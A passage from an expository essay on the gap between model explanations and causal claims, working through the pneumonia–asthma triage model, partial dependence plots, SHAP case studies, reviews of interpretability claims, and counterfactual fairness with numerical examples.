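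Karimi concedes that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge a person needs depends on their aim. This position resembles the conclusion of Chen and colleagues but leads to different advice in both of their main cases. Conditional values are not enough for a biologist who plans to block a gene, because blocking it is an intervention in the cell. A loan applicant who plans to change her finances wants to intervene in her own life, so she needs to know more than how the bank's model responds to its inputs.

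## Asthma and pneumonia: a correct model read as a causal claim

Like the loan applicant, a hospital that uses predictions to decide whom to admit plans to change something in the world, in this case a patient's treatment. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project trained models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project decided against using its most accurate models on patients.

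The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and covered patients admitted between July 1987 and December 1988, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support*, a paper from the same project. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compares eight methods, each trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others. The records contained 46 features for each patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and any history of asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

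Neural networks predicted pneumonia deaths most accurately. A less accurate method learned readable if-then rules, one of which surprised the researchers by implying that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

The rule correctly described the records. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) gave a second reason in a talk, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both explanations rely on outside knowledge, because the 46 features don't include treatment.

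### Three questions about one patient

Some invented figures show what the model gets right. Without intensive care, 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia and 12% of other patients die. Intensive care multiplies either risk by 0.4. All asthmatics receive it, and so does a random tenth of the others. The two groups are otherwise alike. The death rates in the records are then

- asthmatics: 0.4 × 20% = 8%
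- others: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 0.4 × 12% = 11.3%

A model that receives only the asthma field correctly predicts 8% and 11.3%. We can now ask three questions about a patient with asthma. What would the model predict if a clerk cleared the asthma field? What would her risk have been if she had never had asthma and the hospital had followed its usual practice? And how does asthma affect her risk if the hospital sends her home? (We assume that patients at home have the same risk as patients on an ordinary ward.)

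| Question | With asthma | Without asthma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when the asthma input changes | 8% | 11.3% | −3.3 points |
| Real risk under present care | 8% | 11.3% | −3.3 points |
| Real risk if sent home | 20% | 12% | +8 points |

The first two rows agree. Without asthma, she would have had only a one in ten chance of intensive care, so under present practice having asthma lowers her risk of dying. The model counterfactual answers a causal question correctly, but triage depends on a different one. The model estimates P(death | asthma), while the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)).

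If the hospital sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would start with the asthmatics, and 200 of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 80. The model's prediction of 8% is accurate only if asthmatics receive the care that the hospital would use the prediction to allocate.

The size of the error in a real hospital would depend on why asthmatics do well. If part of the reason is that they see a doctor sooner, that part of their advantage would remain if they were treated at home. The records aren't enough to determine the reason, and they contain no information about how any patients fare at home, because everyone in them had been admitted to a hospital.

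An insurer that wants to know how many of its customers will die under present care needs the second row, which the model provides. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore calls such a model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Repairing the model

The researchers knew several ways to stop a model from treating asthma as a good sign. The table shows what the model in the invented example would predict for an asthmatic under each method, if a tenth of all patients have asthma. The correct prediction for triage is 20%.

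| Repair | Predicted risk for an asthmatic |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Delete the asthma field and retrain | 11.0% |
| Retrain without asthmatics | 11.3% |
| Record every asthmatic as having died and retrain | 100% |
| Set the asthma weight in a logistic regression to zero | 11.3% |
| Set that weight to the true difference in log odds without care | 18.9% |

Deleting the field makes asthmatics look average, which is still far too safe. In the real data it might achieve even less, because the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, from which a model could partly infer asthma. Recording all asthmatics as dead would get them admitted, but the output would no longer be a probability of death. Only the last repair comes close to 20%, and it requires someone to know the effect of untreated asthma already. (It falls slightly short because the figure for other patients still includes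 the tenth who received intensive care.)

The researchers could have repaired the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected them because they worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a neural network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

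For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect and redraw each part. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the first as higher risk 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. It too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning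 method had produced no rules about them.

A readable model therefore helps, but only a person who knows how hospitals work can tell why a curve slopes the way it does. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted medical knowledge. Other curves look reasonable but would mislead in the same way. For example, the model assigns a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody measured, presumably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. Cancelling the test would lower a patient's predicted risk without making her healthier.

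### When changing an input estimates a real effect

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, set out conditions under which changing a model's input does reveal the effect of a real feature on the outcome. They start from the *partial dependence plot*, a chart that the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To draw one for asthma, a program sets the asthma field to 1 for every patient in the data, leaves the other fields alone and averages the predictions. It then does the same with 0. For a model g, a feature S and the remaining features C, the plot shows

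g_S(x_S) = E[g(x_S, X_C)],

which is the marginal expectation that some Shapley values use. Pearl's *back-door formula* gives the effect of really setting the feature to x_S on the average outcome Y:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] dP(x_C).

If the model's prediction equals the average outcome among people with the same features, the two right-hand sides are identical. Janzing and colleagues applied the same formula to the model's output. For the real outcome, three conditions have to hold:

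- None of the other features is downstream of the feature in question.
- The other features block every back-door path, which is a path of association that enters the feature through one of its causes. A confounder that nobody recorded leaves such a path open.
- The model predicts well. Because the formula combines each value of the feature with everybody's other features, the predictions have to be good for those combinations too.

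The pneumonia records show how the third condition can fail. In 91% of them the heart rate is entered as 0, which means it was either normal or not measured, and no patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model still returns a risk for a heart rate of 80, but it was trained on no patients with that entry.

Adding a field for intensive care would not solve the hospital's problem. In the invented example, it would make the first condition fail for asthma, because asthma affects whether a patient gets intensive care. If a clerk clears the asthma field and leaves the care field at "yes", the prediction falls from 8% to 4.8%. In the model without a care field, clearing the asthma field raised the prediction from 8% to 11.3%. Both models are correct, but the one with the care field holds care fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves in general that partial dependence plots show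 only direct effects, and defines a total dependence plot that adds the indirect ones.

For triage, the hospital wants to predict the asthmatic patient's risk of death with care held fixed at "no". But every asthmatic in the records received intensive care, so the model would have to predict for a combination absent from the records. A decision tree that splits the patients by care first would put her with the untreated patients, none of whom have asthma, and predict 12%. A logistic regression would add the separate contributions of asthma and care and predict 19%. Both models match all the death rates in the records exactly, so no test on held-out patients could show which to trust. The logistic regression comes close to 20% only because care reduces the risk by a similar factor in both groups, which can't be checked from the records either. The hospital would need records of some asthmatics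 who missed intensive care for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

Zhao and Hastie find a similar change of sign in data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Houses further from the main employment centres are more expensive. Zhao and Hastie read this as the total effect of distance, because an area's other features are unlikely to affect its location. When they change only the distance input in a random forest and draw a curve for each area, a greater distance lowers the predicted price, mostly for areas very close to the centres. So people may pay more to live near work if crime and everything else are the same, but areas near work tend to have more crime.

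The authors admit that the causal assumptions behind these readings are their own subjective judgments. They recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses, which an experiment or a carefully designed observational study can then test.

### Identifying direct causes

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to use less causal knowledge by asking only whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome, not how large its effect is. They measure the change in the prediction when a yes-or-no feature goes from 0 to 1 and the other inputs stay the same, averaged over the data.

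They prove that this average is nonzero for direct causes and zero for all other features if the data include every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model has learned the true probabilities, and any independence in the data comes from the causal structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel out. The user doesn't need to know how the features affect each other, which would be an advantage in fields such as genetics.

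The asthma example violates the first assumption, since nobody recorded intensive care. A second theorem by Cheng and colleagues covers hidden direct causes that have a recorded cause or effect. It implies that asthma should have a non-zero average, both because asthma is a direct cause of death and because it is a cause of intensive care. The average is −3.3 points. But the theorem doesn't cover the sign, and the direct effect of asthma is harmful whether or not the patient receives care.

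The result also depends on the last assumption. If intensive care multiplied the risk by 0.574 instead of 0.4, both groups would die at a rate of 11.5%. The average would be zero and asthma would not affect the model's prediction, even though sending asthmatics home would be as dangerous as before.

In simulations with 40 to 80 variables, the features with non-zero averages agreed with the true direct causes more than 90% of the time when the data included every variable. Agreement fell to as little as 69% when some hidden causes had no recorded cause or effect. (The formula printed for this score could never give less than 100%, so it isn't clear whether the score counts features wrongly identified as causes.)

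Another test used an artificial car insurance data set, in which the direct causes of a claim's cost were the damage to the car, its value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six inputs with the largest averages in the logistic regression all described direct causes, but in the random forest, two inputs for accident severity, which was not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth.

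### Discounts, bug reports and advertising

The documentation of SHAP, the software for Shapley values, contains a simulation that shows several of these problems in one model. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues used equations to simulate 10,000 customers of an invented subscription company. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict renewals from eight features. They withheld two other variables from the model, how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs she has encountered.

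Because the authors wrote the equations, they could compare the pattern in the Shapley values with the true effects.

| Feature | Effect the model suggests | True effect on renewal | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | positive | none | hidden confounder |
| Discount | negative | small, positive | hidden confounder |
| Advertising | positive | none | recorded confounders |
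| Sales calls | positive but too small | positive | downstream feature in the model |
| State of the economy | positive | positive | none |

Customers who need the product use it more and so encounter more bugs. They are also more likely to report those bugs and to renew. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. This can easily reverse the sign of the association between discounts and renewal. In the equations, the largest possible discount, 50%, raises the log odds of renewal by 0.175, while one additional unit of need, about one standard deviation among customers, raises them by 1.26 even before counting its effect on usage.

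The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product a lot or had a recent upgrade, and heavy use and recent upgrades both increase renewals. XGBoost tends to produce simple models, so its model used advertising as a summary of the two. Dillon and colleagues point out that this error is harder to catch than the one about bugs. A manager could easily believe that advertising works and spend more on it, while no engineer would agree to add bugs to increase renewals.

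The economy is the one feature in the table that the model gets right, because it varies independently of everything else that affects renewal.

For advertising, the authors used *double machine learning*, which takes three steps:

1. Train a model to predict advertising from the other recorded features.
2. Train a second model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of renewal that the second model failed to predict is related to the part of advertising that the first failed to predict.

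If advertising worked, customers who received more of it than their other features predict should also renew more often than those features predict. The method found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). This is correct, but the test was weak, because in the equations usage and the time since the last upgrade determine advertising almost completely, apart from a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99. With so little independent variation, the method could easily have missed a moderate effect.

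For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. The method can adjust only for recorded confounders, and nobody recorded how much customers need the product.

Sales calls require the opposite correction. A call adds 0.035 to the log odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.13 by increasing her need for the product. The model attributes most of the effect to interactions because they are a separate input. Adjusting for interactions in double machine learning would also remove their part of the effect, so the authors drop them and train a model on sales calls alone, which comes closer to the true effect. When it is unclear whether a feature is a confounder or downstream, they advise adjusting for it, because failing to adjust for a confounder can produce effects that don't exist,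 while adjusting for a downstream feature tends to hide or split real ones.

To find the effect of discounts, the company could offer them at random. It could also encourage a random group of customers to do something and compare them with the rest (instrumental variables). Or it could use a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as a benefit that starts at a certain revenue, and compare customers just above and just below it. Hospitals have fewer options, because randomizing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical, as Caruana and colleagues note. Sending asthmatics with pneumonia home at random clearly would be.

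## School grades and business data: scientific conclusions drawn from a model

Like the biologists who rank genes in leukaemia, many researchers train a model to learn something about the world, such as what makes a good harvest, and don't plan to act on its predictions. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) ask when a description of a model also describes the phenomenon it predicts.

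In the running example, an imaginary researcher called Laura wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills. The data are real and come from two Portuguese state schools. They include pupils' ages, their parents' education, and their grades in Portuguese and mathematics, which run from 0 to 20.

Laura first fits a straight line:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

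The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, and the line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with that grade. Each extra point in Portuguese is associated with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. This interval is valid only if the relationship is a straight line and the errors behave as the method assumes. If so, every number in the formula describes a property of pupils.

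She then trains a neural network on all the features. Its mean squared error on new pupils is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, so a typical error falls from 4 grade points to about 3. The network also uses more features, so the comparison doesn't show how much its flexible form helps. None of the network's weights can be interpreted like the 0.77, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights.

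Freiesleben and colleagues propose to learn about pupils from the predictions of the network as a whole. Some researchers hope instead to find a meaning for a network's individual parts. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that this will work in general, and cite an image-recognition network in which a single unit responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

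People examine a model's predictions for two purposes. In a *model audit*, an auditor checks the model for mistakes or for violations of legal and ethical rules. The auditor is sceptical of the model and already has a standard to compare it with. In *scientific inference*, a scientist uses the model to learn about the world. She doesn't have the answer yet and has to trust the model, so she should rely on it only after several rounds of auditing.

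An auditor may want to know how the model responds to a combination of inputs that no pupil has, but that response teaches a scientist nothing about pupils. Freiesleben and colleagues think that much of the controversy over measures of feature importance comes from confusing the two purposes. Chen and colleagues drew a similar line between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data, but Freiesleben and colleagues turn it into a procedure:

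1. State the question as a quantity in the data distribution. Laura asks for E[Y | P], the average maths grade Y among pupils with a given Portuguese grade P.
2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it.
3. Find a calculation that gives the right answer for the best predictor, and nearly the right answer for any model close to it. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a *property descriptor*.
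4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Quantify the uncertainty.

The second step depends on how the model was trained. Predicting the average outcome among people with the same features minimises expected squared error, while predicting their median outcome minimises expected absolute error. A network trained to minimise absolute error would therefore suit a question about medians better than Laura's question about averages.

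Her network minimises squared error, so its ideal version is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], where X contains all the features. To get from there to a question about one feature, she averages over the others among pupils who have the same Portuguese grade:

E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P].

The right-hand side is the *conditional partial dependence plot*. For a Portuguese grade of 8, it averages the predictions for pupils who actually have an 8. The ordinary partial dependence plot, as in the pneumonia case, averages the predictions for all pupils, with each one's Portuguese grade set to 8.

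Suppose a simple model predicts a pupil's maths grade as 6 + 0.5 × P − 2 × F, where P is the pupil's Portuguese grade and F is the number of classes the pupil has failed in the past. Pupils with an 8 in Portuguese have failed one class on average, pupils with a 14 have failed none, and the average for all pupils is 0.3.

| Calculation | Portuguese grade 8 | Portuguese grade 14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
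| Conditional plot | 8.0 | 13.0 | 5 |
| Ordinary plot | 9.4 | 12.4 | 3 |

If a clerk changes one pupil's Portuguese grade from 8 to 14, the prediction also rises by 3, so the ordinary plot gives the model counterfactual. The conditional plot compares two groups of real pupils, who differ in past failures as well as Portuguese grades. Laura asked about these groups, so her answer is 5 if the model is accurate.

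### The curve and its uncertainty

Few pupils share the same grade, so the average for each grade is unreliable. Laura therefore adds six copies of the data in which she shifts every Portuguese grade by one, two or three points up or down. She justifies these shifts by pointing out that pupils have good and bad days and teachers don't grade consistently. She then averages the network's predictions at each grade. The resulting curve suggests that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between 8 and 17, whereas the straight line had to have the same slope everywhere.

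The curve can be wrong because Laura averages over a limited number of pupils (*estimation error*) or because her network differs from the best predictor (*model error*). Resampling the data shows how much both errors make the curve vary. The curve is fairly stable between 8 and 17 but very uncertain outside that range, where there are few pupils, so the flat ends may not be real. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error.

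The confidence bands for model error are valid only if the training method finds the best predictor on average over many possible data sets, which nobody can test. If the method always flattened the curve too much, the bands could be narrow and still not contain the true curve.

Freiesleben and colleagues see the main use for models where features are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, because a model can then predict the missing outcomes. They advise against using a model if a researcher can calculate the answer more reliably in another way. Laura already has the maths grades, so averaging them directly might well be enough to answer her simple question without a network.

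Their list of usable methods includes conditional Shapley values, and also counterfactual explanations, provided the search for a counterfactual is limited to realistic combinations of features and uses a suitable measure of similarity. For a pupil with a low predicted grade, the search would then find the most similar kind of pupil who can be expected to do well. This describes other pupils and doesn't tell her what her own grade would have been if she had studied more.

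### Why the curve can't justify tutoring

Freiesleben and colleagues stress that models trained in this way represent only associations, the lowest level of the ladder of causation. So Laura can't conclude from the model that tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' maths grades. She also can't tell whether a particular pupil who isn't a native speaker would have done better in maths with early tutoring.

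In the invented example, the difference of 5 would be the same whatever caused it. Suppose that failing a class discourages pupils in both subjects, that Portuguese also helps with mathematics, and that the back-door conditions from the pneumonia case hold. Raising a pupil's Portuguese grade from 8 to 14 would then add 3 points to the mathematics grade on average, as in the ordinary plot. If instead both grades reflect an unrecorded trait such as diligence, the effect of raising the Portuguese grade could be zero, and neither plot would show this.

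The advice to use conditional methods for learning about the world applies to questions about associations. For a causal question, the ordinary plot can be the right one. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this exception and mention two others, one where the features all cause the outcome and don't affect each other, and one where the training data include interventions.

Philosophers disagree about how much a model can teach us. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Sullivan argued in 2020 that people can learn about the world from such models as long as they can assess the *link uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon. Laura's confidence bands assess part of that link, because they indicate how far her curve may be from the real averages. They don't indicate how far those averages are from the effect of tutoring, and the pneumonia models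 had the same gap between averages and effects.

Watson (2022) agrees with Freiesleben and colleagues that conditional methods are faithful to the phenomenon, but he reads their results causally. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a causal reading needs further assumptions. The invented example supports them, because the conditional difference of 5 faithfully describes the pupils whether or not Portuguese helps anyone with mathematics.

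### What business researchers conclude from SHAP and LIME

Published work often draws conclusions about the world from a model without discussing that step. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed business papers that use SHAP or LIME. LIME explains a single prediction by varying the person's inputs slightly, running the model on each variation and fitting a simple linear formula to the outputs.

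The updated review covers papers up to January 2026. The researchers searched a publication database for business papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, added working papers, and checked by hand which ones used the methods, stopping at 150. A second search, limited to leading journals, found 56. Removing duplicates left 181 papers, of which 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME.

Human coders and a language model, GPT-5.2, then classified each paper, and the researchers reread the papers on which the two disagreed. The criteria for misuse were strict. A paper had to present the explanations as facts about the real outcome, derive advice for managers or policymakers from them, and give no warning that they apply only to the model. (It also needed a severity score of 4, although the scale printed in the instructions ends at 3.)

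| Papers | Number | Share with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals | 56 | 16.1% |
| All others | 125 | about 54% |
| Total | 181 | 42.5% |

The middle row can be calculated from the other two. The total of 42.5% depends on how many papers came from each search, and the first search stopped at 150 papers while the second included every paper found in leading journals, so the total isn't an estimate for business research as a whole.

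Some of the 42.5% may have reached true conclusions, because the figure does not count only false causal claims. Under the instructions to GPT-5.2, even "X is associated with higher Y" counts as misuse if Y is the real outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues would accept that sentence from a researcher who had used a conditional method on an accurate model and reported the uncertainty. But Wang and colleagues cite the example of Park and Kim, who took SHAP values to indicate which smartphone features customers prefer. A manufacturer might redesign a phone because of that.

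### When explanations match the data

To find out how safe this step is, Wang and colleagues generated 81 artificial data sets from known equations, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. They varied the number of features, the strength of a correlation, and how many squared terms and interactions the equations contained. For each data set they trained many models, chose the best and compared its explanations with the equations in two ways:

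- *Direction alignment* is how often a change in a feature moves its credit in the same direction as the true outcome.
- *Strength alignment* is the rank correlation between the order of importance in the model and the order in the true equations. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical.

Both were high on average but much lower on some data sets. In the worst cases, strength alignment for SHAP and direction alignment for LIME each fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than chance. A researcher with real data doesn't have the equations, so she can't check whether her data set is one of the bad cases.

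Correlation between features did the most damage, partly because of the design. The procedure makes one feature correlated with another, and in the third of the data sets with the highest setting, the two are exact copies. No method could learn from those data which copy has the larger effect. Real data often contain near-copies, though, so the problem isn't artificial.

In another respect the test was easy, because the equations contain no hidden confounders and the true direction of an effect is defined with all other features held fixed. Hidden confounders would add further errors to those measured here, such as the subscription company's result about discounts.

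More accurate models tended to give better explanations, with an increase of five percentage points in accuracy associated with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. But high accuracy wasn't enough to ensure a good explanation. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points of each other, and ranked the features by their SHAP values. In one data set with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. This is called the *Rashomon effect*, in which many models predict about equally well but use the features differently.

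The effect suggests training several good models and comparing their explanations as a practical check. When the explanations ranked the features similarly, the rankings also tended to be right, with a correlation of 0.79 between agreement and strength alignment for SHAP. For direction alignment, the correlation was only 0.33. Comparing the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the rankings, with a correlation of 0.09.

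When models disagree, there is therefore good reason to doubt their conclusions, but they can also agree on an error that comes from the data. The pneumonia models agreed about asthma because the pattern was in the records.

According to the paper's main text, averaging the explanations of the ten models improved direction alignment for SHAP, but according to the appendix, averaging made it significantly worse, so the paper does not establish either effect.

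Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They approve of a study by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for treatment effects. The second step needs causal assumptions of its own, but it at least addresses the question a restaurant owner would ask.

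### Claims about the inside of language models

Research on the internal workings of language models has a similar gap between wording and evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) collects 186 claims from 50 papers and compares the level of the ladder that each claim's method reaches with the level that its wording implies.

Suppose a simple classifier can predict from a chatbot's internal activity whether the chatbot will refuse a request. This is evidence of an association, the first level. A researcher who alters the activity and sees more refusals has evidence from an intervention, the second level. In the audit, "the model encodes refusal" is a third-level claim, so a paper that made it using only the classifier would have evidence two levels below the claim.

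Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method allows, 76 of them by one level and 23 by two. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement.

The audit and the business review measure different things, though their results look similar. Wang and colleagues counted papers that drew conclusions about real outcomes from a model's predictions. The claims in the audit are about the inside of models, and none of the gaps is between a model and its customers or patients. These gaps are also easier to close, because a researcher can alter a network's activity and run it again, while a business researcher can't rerun last year with different smartphones.

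The typical one-level gap arises when researchers alter part of a network, see the network's behaviour change and call that part "the circuit" for the behaviour. The experiment shows that the part can change the behaviour, but other parts might be able to do so too. The researchers would have to rule that out to justify calling it "the" circuit.

The figure of 53.5% is uncertain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the labelling under human oversight. When seven models labelled the same claims with fixed instructions, the share labelled as worded too strongly ranged from 34% to 66%, and was 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. The original figure drops to 47% if we accept the 12 claims that are too strong only because of conventional phrases.

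The audit's results depend heavily on how it classifies words like "encodes", which many researchers use to mean only that something can be read off from the network's activity. The audit places the word at the third level, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. They say the audit measures how readers could understand the wording and shouldn't be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One paper they discuss claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm inside a network. Its methods couldn't show that much, but several other groups have since replicated its findings.

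## The red car: when an attribute flip and counterfactual fairness disagree

To test whether its model discriminates by race, a company can run an *attribute flip*. It changes only the race recorded in a person's file and checks whether the prediction changes. This is a model counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a test that uses a world counterfactual instead. By their definition, a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

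### The definition

Let A be the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, U the background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with A = a and X = x, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The subscript A←a′ means that we run the causal equations with A set to a′. Both sides start from the same real person, so the calculation takes the usual three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

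The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that aren't downstream of A. A model may also use downstream features if their dependence on A cancels out. The definition doesn't require accuracy, so deciding by coin flip is counterfactually fair.

### The insurance example in numbers

Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of a certain race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents.

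```
race ────► red-car preference ◄──── aggressiveness ────► accidents
```

They use general linear equations, so the numbers here are invented. Let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let aggressiveness U follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Red-car preference and accidents, the latter measured relative to the average, are

X := A + U
Y := 2U.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and fits a straight line to X alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 2 / 1.25 = 1.6, and the model is 1.6X − 0.8. If the insurer includes race, the best model is 2(X − A).

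Consider a driver with A = 0 and U = 1, and therefore X = 1.

| Model | Prediction | Race input changed to 1 | Had her race been 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6X − 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2(X − A) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first model passes the attribute flip, as any model without a race input must. But if the driver had belonged to the other group, she would have had a stronger taste for red cars (X = 2) and the model would have predicted 2.4, so it is not counterfactually fair. The second model fails the flip but is counterfactually fair, because X − A equals U, her aggressiveness, which would have been the same in either group.

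In the second model, race has a direct effect of −2 on the prediction and an indirect effect of +2 through the car, and the two cancel out. The flip measures only the direct effect. Its result of 0 is the correct prediction for a different driver, one from the other group who likes red cars as much as she does but is less aggressive (U = 0). A red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group that likes red cars anyway, so the insurer has to know a driver's race to interpret her choice of car.

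The first model predicts 0.8 on average for one group and −0.8 for the other, although both groups have the same accident rate. It is also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.8 compared with zero. Leaving race out can therefore "introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world", as Kusner and colleagues put it.

### When adding race is not enough

In the paper's second example, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Because housing is segregated, race affects which neighbourhood a person lives in, and police make more arrests in neighbourhoods they patrol heavily. Unlike the red car, the neighbourhood is a cause of the outcome.

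Again X := A + U, but X now describes the neighbourhood and U the other factors that affect both where people live and whether the police arrest them. The arrest score is Y := 2U + X. The best model with both X and A as inputs is 3X − 2A, which predicts the score perfectly. For a person with A = 0 and U = 1, it gives 3. Changing only the race input lowers this to 1. If she had belonged to the other group, X would have been 2 and the prediction would have risen to 3 × 2 − 2 = 4, so the flip gets the direction of the real effect wrong.

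The model 3(X − A) + 0.5 is counterfactually fair and gives her 3.5 in either case. It is deliberately less accurate at predicting the arrest records, because some of the difference in arrests comes from where the police patrol. Even a perfect forecast of who will default on a loan can be counterfactually unfair. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of one group, some of those people will default because they have no job, and a forecast that includes this effect passes the prejudice on.

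### First-year grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and the entrance exam. A fair predictor can rely on weaker or stronger causal assumptions, which they sort into three levels:

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that aren't downstream of race or sex. It requires only knowing which features those are. Here there were none, because the researchers believed that both scores were affected.
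- Level 2 assumes a hidden variable, which they call knowledge, that affects college grades, exam scores and first-year grades alongside race and sex. An algorithm estimates each student's knowledge and predicts from that.
- Level 3 assumes that each score is the sum of a contribution from race and sex and a personal remainder that is independent of them. The predictor uses only the remainders, just as the fair insurance model uses X − A.

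They trained on 80% of the students and measured the typical error (root mean squared error) on the rest.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors have errors about 5% and 6% larger than those of the predictor that uses all features. This is a small loss of accuracy, though first-year grades are hard to predict with any of these methods.

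The researchers also tested whether the first two predictors were counterfactually fair. They fitted the Level 2 equations to the data and generated scores for the students, first with their recorded race and sex and then with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex hardly did, because the fitted equations contained only a weak effect of sex on the scores. The predictor without race and sex came closer to fairness than the one that included them, the reverse of the insurance example. In the Level 2 equations, race directly affects first-year grades, so a predictor that has race as an input learns to reproduce that effect.

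This test assumes that the Level 2 equations are true. Kusner and colleagues defend this as normal practice, since researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that fit the methods' assumptions. The test does show what the ordinary predictors would do if the equations were true, but it can't show that the equations hold for real law students.

### Equations that no experiment can test

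Kusner and colleagues admit that even experiments on every variable could not, in general, confirm such equations. Ricardo Silva, one of those colleagues, shows why in a later note, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). His argument also applies to the red car.

Suppose each person has two levels of aggressiveness, U₀ if she grows up in group 0 and U₁ if she grows up in group 1, and both follow the same bell curve. If U₀ and U₁ are always equal, this is the original example, and 2(X − A) is counterfactually fair. If their correlation is only 0.5, drivers with U₀ = 1, like ours, have an average U₁ of 0.5, so her prediction would on average have been 1 instead of 2 if she had grown up in group 1. With no correlation, it would on average have been 0. The model is counterfactually unfair to her in the last two cases, but the data on race, cars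 and accidents look exactly the same in all three. As in the perfect drug trial, even random assignment would not tell us which case is true, because nobody grows up in both groups.

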